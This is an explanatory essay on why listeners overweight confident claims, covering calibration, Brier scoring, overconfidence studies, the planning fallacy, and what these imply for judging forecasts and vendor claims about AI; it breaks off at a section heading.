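# Why people overrate confident claims about new technology, and what this does to judgements of AI progress

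## What does it mean to overrate a confident claim?

People rely on many claims they cannot check. A patient takes a surgeon's word about an operation, and a firm buying software takes the supplier's word about what the product can do. Listeners judge such claims partly by how sure the speaker seems, taking certainty as a sign of knowledge. Psychologists call this shortcut the confidence heuristic. It can be sensible, since some speakers are sure because they know. It misleads when the speaker is surer than the facts justify, or sounds sure for reasons unrelated to the facts. Both can easily happen with new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), because few listeners can test the claims and many of the claims are about the future.

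People overrate a confident claim when they give it too much weight. To say what the right weight would be, we need some definitions and a little arithmetic.

### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence is how sure a speaker says or shows they are, in words, in manner or as a probability. Accuracy is how often the speaker is right. Calibration is how well the two match. When a calibrated speaker calls things 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Calibration can therefore be judged only over a set of claims. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that doesn't show poor calibration, because about three in ten such days should be dry.

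Weather forecasters took up this problem early because they make many forecasts and soon learn the results. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Rain was more frequent when the stated probability was higher, but after forecasts of 80% or more, it rained only about half the time.

Brier also proposed a way of scoring such forecasts that forecasters still use. For a yes-or-no question, it squares the difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of these squares over many questions. Lower is better, with 0 for perfect forecasts and 1 for being completely certain and wrong every time.

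Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions and picks the right answer to seven of them. Her score depends on how sure she says she is:

| Confidence stated each time | Penalty when right | Penalty when wrong | Average over 7 right, 3 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Her answers are the same in every row, but saying 95% instead of 70% worsens her score from 0.21 to 0.2725. That is worse than the 0.25 anybody can get by knowing nothing and saying 50% to everything.

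If she is right with frequency q and always states confidence p, her average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for poor calibration and is zero only when p equals q. Here it is (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625, which is exactly the gap between the two scores. The second term, 0.21, remains because she cannot tell which three of her answers are wrong.

Good forecasting therefore takes more than calibration, and a speaker who never sounds sure isn't ideal either. Brier's original formula adds the errors for both outcomes, which doubles the scores. In his example of ten real forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.42. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.19, because they separated the wet occasions from the dry ones. Brier noted that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or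 100%, provided that the forecaster has the skill to make them.

### Three forms of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that researchers have called "overconfidence". *Overestimation* is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got three. *Overplacement* is overrating oneself relative to others, as when she believes she came top but half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is being surer than one's accuracy warrants, for example by giving a range that is too narrow.

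People can overestimate their own performance while underrating themselves relative to others, which suggests that an inflated ego does not explain all three errors. Moore and Healy gave 82 people eighteen ten-question quizzes, some easy and some very hard, and paid them partly for predicting the scores well. On the hard quizzes, where the average score was below 1, people overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points. Yet they also underplaced themselves by 1.36 points, believing they had done worse relative to a randomly chosen person than they had. On the easy quizzes, they instead underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points and overplaced themselves by 0.48.

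Moore and Healy's explanation relies on imperfect information rather than ego. People are unsure how well they did and know even less about how others did, so their guesses move towards what they expected beforehand, and move further for others. Someone who expected 5 and scored 1 might guess 2 for herself and 3 for the rest. She has both overestimated her score and underplaced herself.

People showed overprecision, or too much certainty that their estimates were accurate, at every level of quiz difficulty. Ranges to which they gave about 90% probability contained the true score only 73.1% of the time. The gap was widest before they had seen the quiz, when the ranges contained the true score 55.1% of the time. Taking the quiz reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

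Overprecision, or being too sure that a belief is correct, is the most important form of overconfidence in claims about technology. A company may overestimate its product or overplace it against a rival's, and both errors make the product look better than it is. Overprecision can work in either direction, because a person can be too sure that a machine will do something by 2030 or too sure that it won't.

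A listener who has caught someone being overconfident about one subject should discount that person's claims about the next, but only somewhat. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* reports a joint study of 942 US adults by two research teams that had disagreed on the question. It used tasks on which performance was more or less random, and people who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, likewise found a stable core common to all three forms of overconfidence. But they add that the correlations between single measures tend to be modest, so one display of overconfidence is weak evidence about the same person's next claim.

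### How much weight a claim deserves

Overrating a confident claim is an error by the listener, who gives it more weight than the speaker's record, evidence and incentives warrant.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied the closely related problem of how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five things the layperson can go on: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past record. Goldman thinks past record may be the best. He reluctantly gives a little weight to manner, because an expert who answers a rival's points quickly and smoothly may have already thought them through, though a witness can be coached to answer the same way.

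Probability theory gives a rule for how much an assertion should change a listener's belief. The listener begins with some odds that the claim is true. When the speaker asserts it, the listener should multiply those odds by the chance that this speaker would say so if the claim were true, divided by the chance that they would say so if it were false. This ratio depends on the speaker's knowledge and honesty. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* builds a model of this kind around the expert's expertise and trustworthiness.

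Take a claim that a buyer would put at 10% before hearing anyone. A salesman makes it, and salesmen of this sort would do so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 1.5, and the buyer should move from 10% to about 14%. If the same words come from an independent tester who would say them 90% of the time if true and only 10% if false, the ratio is 9 and the buyer should go to 50%. A buyer who goes to 50% on the salesman's word has overrated the claim, however sincerely the salesman made it. (The figures are invented, but the gap between 14% and 50% gives an idea of how much incentives can matter.)

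The same ratio shows how much evidence supporters add to a claim. If commentators would repeat a laboratory director's prediction just as readily whether it was true or false, then, on Goldman's analysis, their repetition adds nothing to the director's word, even if there are a hundred of them.

Trusting a confident person can still be reasonable. If a speaker has a long record of being right 95% of the time when she says she is 95% sure, listeners should give her next such claim a 95% probability. The standard doesn't always give a precise figure, because listeners rarely know the two probabilities in the ratio, and judging a credential or an argument can itself take expertise. Often we can say only that the evidence supported a probability between, say, 10% and 40%, but that is enough to show that a listener who was certain overrated the claim.

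### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

Whether a claim turns out to be true does not by itself show whether a listener overrated it. A listener who rightly gives each of ten claims a 70% chance of being true should expect about three of them to be false, and those three are no evidence of bias. Somebody who became certain that a product would work because its founder spoke well on stage overrated the claim, even if the product then worked.

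People tend to judge a decision partly by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions. The sample was small, but the finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The success and failure ratings differed by between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect, and a clear difference remained even among people who said that outcomes should not count. These experiments concern surgery, not beliefs about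 technology, but anyone who calls people fools for having believed a prediction that failed risks making the same error.

Outcomes have some value as evidence. Baron and Hershey note that a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision when an observer does not know what the decision-maker knew, and that a run of similar cases can teach people the actual probabilities. One failed prediction therefore shows little about those who believed it. But if a speaker makes fifty predictions at "95%" and half are wrong, that record shows a good deal about how much weight the next one deserves. Experiments can also detect overrating, by keeping the claim and its evidence fixed, changing only how confident the speaker sounds, and measuring whether belief moves further than it should.

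### Forecasts, vendors' claims and denials

Claims about AI come in several kinds, and listeners can go wrong about each of them in different ways.

A **forecast** is a claim about something that has not happened yet, such as "by the end of 2030, AI systems will do most of the work of accountants". Even full access to today's systems cannot settle it, so the listener has to judge the speaker's reasoning and track record.

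A **vendor's statement of present performance** is a claim about what a product does now. For example, in August the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC 2026), a consumer-protection agency, finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. The payment settles allegations that they deceived customers about "Active Listening", a marketing service they advertised as AI-powered. Such a claim is true or false on the day of the sale, but usually only the seller can look inside the product to check.

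A **confident denial** is a claim that AI cannot or will not do something, such as "no AI system will ever be able to run a company". A person who gives an event a 5% chance is exactly as sure as one who gives it 95%. If the event happens, the 5% forecast gets a squared-error penalty of 0.9025, the same as a 95% forecast of something that fails to happen. Denials still easily pass for caution, because the speaker promises nothing and sells nothing. Saying "never" also protects the speaker, because the claim has no deadline and only the event itself can prove it wrong.

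### Why claims about new technology are hard to check

The rain forecasters who tried out Brier's score were predicting six-hour periods, so they could build up a record in months. A person who predicts what AI will do in ten years has to wait ten years for one result. Goldman uses an eclipse due in Santa Fe in 2130 to show that a claim only specialists can judge now may become one that anyone can check later, in this case by looking up. A speaker who is repeatedly right in this way earns trust even from people who don't understand the method, but people who forecast slow technologies can't build up that kind of record. Somebody who claims 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time will still get three predictions out of three right about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Most technology forecasters can offer only a short run of correct predictions, which barely distinguishes such a person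 from a real expert.

Vague wording adds to the problem because it makes a claim hard to score. Brier's method requires outcomes that don't overlap and that cover every possibility, so that nobody can argue afterwards about which one occurred. "It will rain here before noon" meets this requirement, but "AI will transform medicine" doesn't, because a defender can point to some change in some hospital, a critic can point to all that stayed the same, and neither has to concede. A forecast can count towards someone's record only if it is resolvable, meaning that it has a date and a test clear enough for people to mark it right or wrong later.

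A listener with no record to consult might use the base rate, meaning how often claims of the same kind have turned out true. The surgeon's patient had one, the operation's 8% death rate. A new technology may have few earlier cases, and people can disagree over which ones are similar enough to count. A prediction about AI could be compared with earlier predictions about AI, computers or electricity. Each comparison may give a different rate, and a speaker with a conclusion in mind can choose the one that supports it.

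Much of what the public hears about a new technology comes from people who gain if the public believes them. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap could arise without anybody lying if companies choose to pay for studies of their most promising drugs, but a favourable result from a company-sponsored study is weaker evidence either way. Goldman adds that researchers across a whole field may overstate their findings to outsiders when they compete for funds, in which case agreement among them is less reassuring than it looks. Sceptics of a technology can have interests too, such as a competing product, a threatened profession or a reputation built on earlier doubts, and a listener should discount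 their claims in the same way.

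## Why do people believe confident speakers?

College students tended to prefer an overconfident financial adviser to a reasonably well-calibrated one in three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004). The fictional advisers each stated how likely various stocks were to rise. Students thought the more confident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence also affected how many of his forecasts they thought had been right. Price and Stone concluded that people use the confidence heuristic, which means they treat confidence as a sign of knowledge.

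The students had no grounds for thinking the overconfident adviser was right more often than the other. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that both advisers favoured the same outcome for every stock, so both were right on the same 18 out of 24. The overconfident adviser's stated confidence was about 15 percentage points higher, such as 80% where the other said 65%.

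The students may have compared the two advisers one stock at a time. Suppose a certain kind of stock rises 65% of the time. Whenever one rises, the adviser who said 80% was closer than the adviser who said 65%, so a student who counts wins will see the overconfident adviser win about two times in three. But his average Brier score is worse, at 0.25 against 0.2275, because his misses raise it so much. Sah and colleagues suggest something similar, and if they are right, the students did look at accuracy but measured it in a way that rewards exaggeration.

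### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

According to the rival account, the calibration hypothesis, listeners care whether a speaker's confidence was justified, and confidence makes the speaker less credible when listeners find out it wasn't.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, used invented court cases to test how a witness's confidence affects credibility. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript about a theft on a campus. The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness made a mistake, putting the thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. Students found the confident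 witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was. The mistake hurt the uncertain witness's credibility so little that students were as likely to convict on that testimony as on the testimony of a confident witness who had made no mistake.

In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. The error was unrelated to the accident, but it mattered because it showed that the confident witness could be sure of something and still be wrong.

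In a follow-up, *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) proposed that people start by presuming that a speaker is calibrated. Without other information, they treat confidence as a valid sign of being right, as the confidence heuristic predicts. Once they have evidence of how well the speaker's confidence matches the facts, they use that instead. The two accounts therefore disagree only about listeners who have such evidence.

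Listeners also seem to consider what evidence the speaker had. In two experiments, *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) found that people forgave a confident error based on strong evidence, and marked down a confident speaker who was right by luck. It gives the example of a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin. Another witness confidently identifies the right passenger but, as camera footage shows, could only see the back of his head. Judging speakers by their evidence is close to what a careful listener should do, since a lucky guess is no reason to trust the next one. But it requires knowing what evidence the speaker had, which jurors may learn from camera footage but most listeners never learn.

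### Guessing weights from photographs

Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they saw how the stocks turned out, which seems at odds with the idea that listeners punish unjustified confidence. Sah and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how easily people could check the advice. They designed two experiments in which they set an adviser's confidence and accuracy independently, paid for good answers, and varied the feedback.

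Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by spreading their probability over fourteen ten-pound bands, from 90 to 230 pounds. They then saw which band an adviser had chosen and how confident the adviser was in it, and could revise their answer. The researchers told them that the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Better answers earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

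Each participant had one of four fictional advisers, who was either confident or hesitant and either accurate or inaccurate. The confident advisers were on average 95% sure of the band they chose, and the hesitant ones 30% sure. The accurate advisers chose the right band for five photographs in a row, and the inaccurate ones missed by two to four bands each time.

The first experiment had 184 participants, mostly students, who learned the true weight after each of these five photographs. At the end they rated the adviser on traits such as competence, trustworthiness and reliability, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one credibility score. Accurate advisers scored higher when they were confident (4.00) than when they were hesitant (3.67). Inaccurate advisers scored lower when they were confident (2.23) than when they were hesitant (2.84), as the calibration hypothesis predicts.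 But accuracy affected credibility far more than either confidence or calibration did.

Credibility ratings show what people think of an adviser, which may differ from how far they follow the advice. Researchers measure the latter by the weight of advice, the share of the distance from their own first estimate to the adviser's estimate that people move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

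Weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from their first guess to the adviser's estimate that a person moves. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 from the adviser and settles on 165 has a weight of advice of 0.75. In their first experiment, Sah and colleagues measured it on five further photographs, for which every adviser gave correct advice and stated no confidence. Weight of advice was 0.84 for people whose adviser had been accurate so far and 0.54 for people whose adviser had been inaccurate. Whether the adviser had been confident earlier made no clear difference.

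The second experiment, with 377 participants, varied the feedback. One group learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been, and a second group never learned. A third group could find out by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect answer earned two tickets.

| Feedback on the adviser | Weight of advice, confident adviser | Weight of advice, hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
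| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| One ticket each time | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, the gap between 0.72 and 0.63 is small enough to be chance. The ratings repeated the earlier pattern, as people rated confident but wrong advisers 2.39 and hesitant but wrong ones 2.98. Without feedback, people followed the confident adviser almost completely. They could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones and gave both an average accuracy rating of 3.2.

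People without feedback were more guarded in rating these advisers than in following their advice. They rated the confident, accurate adviser at 3.54, well below the 4.41 given by people who could see the results, yet the two groups followed the advice about equally (0.89 and 0.84). Someone who says they want proof first may therefore already have adopted most of the claim.

In the group that had to pay for feedback, only 35% of people with a confident adviser bought any, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant adviser. Out of five chances, people with the confident adviser bought feedback 0.63 times on average, and those with the hesitant adviser 1.58 times. Among people who never bought any, the confident adviser had a weight of 0.83 and the hesitant one 0.42. Among buyers, the weights were almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.68, though people who chose to buy may have differed from the rest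 to begin with. Confidence increased the influence of bad advice and made people less likely to discover that it was bad.

The 0.93 by itself is not good evidence that the listeners made a mistake. They had been told that the adviser had seen a better picture, and the adviser was 95% sure. If such advisers are usually calibrated, moving nearly all the way to the adviser's answer is correct. The researchers had removed the usual link between confidence and accuracy, and people without feedback could not have known. There is a somewhat stronger case that the people who declined to pay for a check made a mistake, because an undetected error does more harm the more heavily a person relies on the adviser. But someone who presumes calibration has less reason to buy a check on a 95% claim than on a 30% one, and the ticket they had to pay was a real cost.

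Sah and colleagues offer several reasons why Price and Stone's students behaved differently even though they received feedback. Those students made no estimates of their own and apparently earned nothing for accuracy, so they had less reason to pay attention. Their two advisers were also only about 15 points apart, compared with 65 in the weight experiments, and were always right or wrong together. Moderate exaggeration by someone who is usually right may be hard to notice. If so, feedback protects listeners from an adviser who is always sure and always wrong, but much less from one who says 80% when they should say 65%.

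### When it is reasonable to trust confidence

The rule for updating on an assertion also applies to how someone makes it. Sounding certain is evidence that an adviser is good only to the extent that good advisers sound certain more often than poor ones. Suppose a listener thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good or poor, and that good advisers sound certain 60% of the time and poor ones 30%. Hearing certainty doubles the odds that the adviser is good from 1:1 to 2:1, so the listener should now be 67% sure of it. If both kinds sound certain 90% of the time, hearing certainty leaves the odds at 1:1.

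| Good advisers sound certain | Poor advisers sound certain | Belief after hearing certainty | Belief after hearing doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% | 64% |

The figures in the table are invented, but they show why there is no general answer to whether people should trust confidence. The heuristic works in the first row but favours less knowledgeable people in the third, where those who know most are also the most aware of what could go wrong. A group can also move from one row to another. If poor advisers in the first row notice that certainty attracts clients and start to sound certain 60% of the time, as good advisers do, confidence will no longer help clients tell the two apart. Clients who learned the heuristic when it worked will go on using it.

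Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, studied people in a situation similar to the one in the first row of the table. They trace the confidence heuristic to an earlier theoretical proposal by Thomas and McFadyen, which Price and Stone did not know of. In that version, people express confidence in proportion to what they know, and listeners who share their interests let the more confident person decide. If Ava has heard good reports of a restaurant and Ben knows nothing about either place, Ben does well to go along with Ava, even if she never gives her reasons.

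In the first of three experiments, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a suspect among nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture, like those police make from a witness's description, and could describe it to their partner but not show it. On the key trials, one picture was a good likeness of the suspect and the other resembled nobody in particular. The students got 40p each if both chose the right face, 20p each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed, so neither had any reason to bluff.

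Those with the good likeness were more confident than their partners, at 70 out of 100 against 57, and the pair usually went with their choice. Pairs chose the suspect's face in 61% of trials. In a pilot study, people working alone with only the poor likeness had picked that face 7% of the time. Talking made the better-informed partners slightly less accurate. They chose the right face 66% of the time, against 73% for people who worked alone with the good likeness.

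In the second experiment, people matched simple shapes by size instead of matching faces. It is hard to explain why one shape looks closer in size than another, so partners had to rely more on how sure each of them seemed. The better-informed partner now prevailed in 86% of trials and the worse-informed one in 8%. The results were much the same in a third experiment, where pairs could only exchange typed messages, so the heuristic does not depend on how a speaker sounds or looks.

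Unlike Sah and colleagues, Pulford and colleagues did not set confidence independently of knowledge, so some of the persuasion may have come from the reasons people gave. In their third experiment, people who suggested an answer first were more persuasive, even when their evidence was weak. Better-informed partners suggested the answer first in 73% of trials, so speaking first was a fair guide to knowledge on average, but anyone can choose to speak first. Among people with weak evidence, those with more dominant personalities persuaded their partners more often.

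How much a speaker's confidence should count depends heavily on whether the speaker and listener share interests. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer, whose interests conflict with the customer's, confidently promising that a car will last five more years. The dealer may well know more than the customer, but he would say the same about a worse car, so a sensible customer ignores his tone. He belongs in the second row of the table.

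It also matters what a speaker is confident about. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, asked 503 people to judge whether news headlines were accurate. People who were confident in a specific judgement were more likely to be right about it. People who were confident in their abilities in general were more likely to be wrong. "I'm sure about this one" is thus better evidence than "I'm good at spotting these things", although a listener may hear both as confidence. Something similar has happened in research on eyewitnesses. Researchers used to advise police and courts to discount a witness's confidence, but most now accept that confidence does indicate accuracy when a witness identifies a suspect, a reversal that the Psychonomic Society describes in *Black-and-white?*

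People can learn something about an adviser's calibration without seeing the right answer. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019), 46 volunteers judged which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots, then heard a recorded adviser say "I'm sure" or "I think" it was the left or right box. Half the volunteers got no feedback, yet they too came to favour the accurate and the calibrated advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. For example, a volunteer who is certain that the left box held more dots would trust the adviser less after hearing them choose the right box.

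Agreement with one's own opinions is a weak test of an adviser's accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, a listener who is right 70% of the time will agree with an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time in 62% of cases (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and with one who is right 60% of the time in 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. The test also depends on the two people making their errors independently. When they share a mistaken belief, they agree on it and trust each other more than they should.

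### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Some people take strong confidence as a bad sign. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who scored low took high confidence as a mark of expertise. People who scored high tended to take it as a mark of incompetence and saw moderately confident advisers as more expert. The difference disappeared when the situation looked highly certain. Reflective people seem to object to high confidence only when they doubt that anybody could be that sure about the matter in question.

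This seems to conflict with one of Price and Stone's findings. In their third experiment, people with a greater "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thought, seemed more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser. Enjoying thought is different from catching one's own wrong first answers, and perhaps only the second helps here. But the two findings come from different tests, two decades apart, so they aren't enough to settle the question.

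Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. An adviser can even seem more expert with lower average confidence, provided that it varies more. Listeners have a good reason to prefer this, because an adviser who is 90% sure of one prediction and 55% sure of another appears to distinguish easy questions from hard ones, while one who is 95% sure of everything does not.

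Many advisers believe that audiences want certainty, which is one reason speakers overstate. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separately varied whether the adviser seemed unsure and whether the advice itself was uncertain. In baseball examples from *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (Chicago Booth Review, 2020), an adviser who began "I am not sure, but I think" that the Chicago Cubs would win got lower ratings than one who simply predicted a win. But an adviser who gave the Cubs a 57% chance did as well as one who simply predicted a win, and sometimes better. When people had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. However, people disliked the word "probably" when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

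The likely reason is that listeners take "57%" as information about the game, not as an admission of doubt like "I'm not sure". An adviser can state a probability near one half with complete confidence, as bookmakers do.

Ratings might again differ from behaviour, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied ...*, measured whether people followed advice that included a range. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted sports results for money. Everyone saw a best guess, usually from a statistical model, such as that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In the ten sports studies, adding the range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to use the advice in place of their own guess. This small increase appeared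 in nine of the ten studies but was statistically clear in only five. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range may help people see that their own guess is unreasonable when it falls outside that range.

These results don't contradict the weight experiments, where hesitant advisers lost influence. An adviser who is 30% sure that a weight falls within a ten-pound band is saying the band is probably wrong, so listeners should rely on it less. But the football model's best guess was just as good with a range as without one.

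Certainty in words and certainty in manner may also carry different risks for the speaker. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) compared the two in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*. Meikle, quoted by the Mendoza College of Business (2018) in *When overconfidence is an asset, and when it's a liability*, said that candidates who expressed their overconfidence nonverbally remained the most trusted and desirable choice even after people learned that they had been overconfident. An assured posture is harder to hold against a speaker than a spoken "I'm certain" because it makes no specific claim that others can later quote.

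### How soon can a listener check a claim about AI?

None of these experiments used claims about AI. They involved guessing weights, picking stocks and judging witnesses, so applying them to AI is an inference. It rests mainly on the finding that confidence persuades most when feedback is missing or costs money. Sah and colleagues make a similar inference for other fields. They expect overconfidence to hurt weather forecasters and sports tipsters, whose results arrive soon, and to help politicians and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, too conditional or too far off to check.

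Claims about what an AI product does now are often the easiest to check. If a supplier says that its software can summarize contracts without missing a clause, a law firm can try it on fifty old contracts whose contents it knows. But the test takes staff time, so the firm is in the same position as the participants who had to pay for feedback, and a confident enough salesman may make the test seem unnecessary. Anyone who skips the test because a colleague flatly says the software can't read contracts makes the same mistake.

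When only the seller can look inside a product, buyers get no feedback on the seller's claims, even if they are willing to pay for it. The seller's confidence should then influence them more, at least if they forget that the seller, like a used-car dealer, has a reason to exaggerate.

How soon listeners can check a forecast depends on its date. If someone says that an AI system will pass a named test by next June, listeners can find out within months whether it did. Under the calibration hypothesis, a speaker who was certain and wrong should then lose more credibility than one who gave it a 60% chance, but only if the same people remember the claim and hear the result. In the second weight experiment, participants with free feedback had a single adviser and learned straight after each photograph how far off the advice was. The public hears many speakers on AI, a few times each, and rarely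 learns how an old prediction turned out, so even short-term forecasts may get less correction than in a laboratory.

People who hear that AI will do most accounting work by 2040, or that it never will, get no feedback on the claim for over a decade. They are in the same position as the group that followed confident advisers 0.93 of the way, and must rely largely on the speaker's manner and their own prior opinion. If Pescetelli and Yeung are right about how people judge advisers without feedback, those who already expect rapid progress will come to trust confident enthusiasts, and those who already think AI is overblown will come to trust confident sceptics.

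The weight experiments could overstate the effect of confidence on people who follow AI. Participants heard a single adviser and had no reason to suspect a motive, whereas people who follow AI hear confident speakers contradict each other and know that many of them have something to sell. The experiments could also understate the effect, because participants could at least estimate the weight from the photograph, and most people have much less to go on when they hear what a machine will be able to do in 2040.

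## Why are so many public predictions overconfident?

A public prediction can be more confident than the facts warrant for three reasons. The speaker may believe they know more than they do. They may have something to gain from sounding sure, whatever they privately think. Or the public may hear most from overconfident people, in which case predictions in the news would be overconfident even if most forecasters were not. These causes often combine in one person, but researchers have studied them more or less separately.

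### Experts who are honestly too sure

Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked chief financial officers of American companies to predict the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American firms' shares, by giving ranges that would contain the true return about 80% of the time. Moore reports that the ranges contained it less than a third of the time. This looks like honest overprecision, because a finance chief wins no customers by giving a researcher a narrow range.

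Professional economists are also overconfident. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, they estimate the probability of outcomes such as growth between 1 and 2%. Gaskell describes an analysis of 16,559 of these forecasts, which found that the economists were 53% sure of their predictions but right less than a quarter of the time.

Halperin and Mazlish studied average economic forecasts from surveys in 89 countries and found that unusually high forecasts were too high and unusually low ones too low. Forecasters also revised their forecasts too little for the coming year and too much for two or more years ahead. If people forecast AI progress in the same way, a striking or disappointing new product will move their ten-year predictions further than it should.

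Some professions are much less overconfident. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting studies since the 1980s, and the journalist Dan Gardner point out that weather forecasters and professional bridge players are among the best calibrated groups. Weather forecasters learn from quick feedback, which people who predict the state of AI in ten years don't get.

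Colleagues may make the problem worse. *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, by Cheng, Anderson and colleagues, reports six studies in which people adjusted their opinion of themselves to the confidence that others in their group displayed. The studies measured how people rated their own performance, so it is a guess that confidence in forecasts spreads the same way. But a researcher who works among people certain of success, or certain of failure, could sincerely come to share their certainty.

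### Why plans produce early dates

People are especially prone to give early dates for their own projects. The planning fallacy is the confident belief that your own project will go to plan, even though you know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their theses. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% finished by the date they predicted. More than half missed even the date they had given assuming everything would go as badly as possible.

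The students seem to have believed their predictions. In a second study, other students were on average 74% sure that they would finish a school project by the date they named, but they finished 37% of the projects by then. Their predictions were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check them.

To see how people arrive at such dates, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% about problems that might come up, and 7% about earlier projects. The students mostly imagined doing one step after another until the work was finished.

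A story like that gives an early date even when every part is reasonable. Suppose a product needs five steps in sequence, and each has an 80% chance of taking the planned six months and a 20% chance of taking eighteen. The plan adds up to 30 months, but if delays are independent, the chance that all five steps go to plan is only 33% (0.8⁵), and the average total is 42 months. Early finishes rarely make up for the delays, because a six-month step can run a year late but can't finish a year early.

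Experience does little to correct this bias because people explain away their past delays. Students who had finished late tended to blame something temporary and specific to that project, so they saw no reason to expect it again. Recalling past projects didn't help much. The bias toward early predictions disappeared only when students also had to describe how they might finish the new assignment at their usual time relative to the deadline. In that group 60% finished on time, compared with 29% of those who had no such prompt. Their individual predictions were no more accurate, however, because they now predicted too late a finish about as often as too early a one.

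A laboratory head predicting when its next system will be ready is in much the same position as these students, but has a harder task. Buehler and colleagues note that large construction projects sometimes depend on new technologies that prove far more complex and expensive than their advocates expected. The Sydney Opera House was due to open in 1963 at a cost of $7 million, but opened in 1973, scaled down, at a cost of $102 million.

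But the planning fallacy doesn't justify adding years to every forecast about AI. It concerns people's predictions about their own projects. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when somebody else would finish, the observers chose dates that were too late, and an outside sceptic may make the same error. A whole field also contains many projects. If five teams each have a 33% chance of finishing on time and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. "Somebody will have built this by 2030" can therefore be a much safer claim than "we will have built this by 2030", even when the same person makes both. The planning fallacy also can't explain why anyone is certain that something will never happen, although overprecision can.

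### What advisers gain by sounding certain

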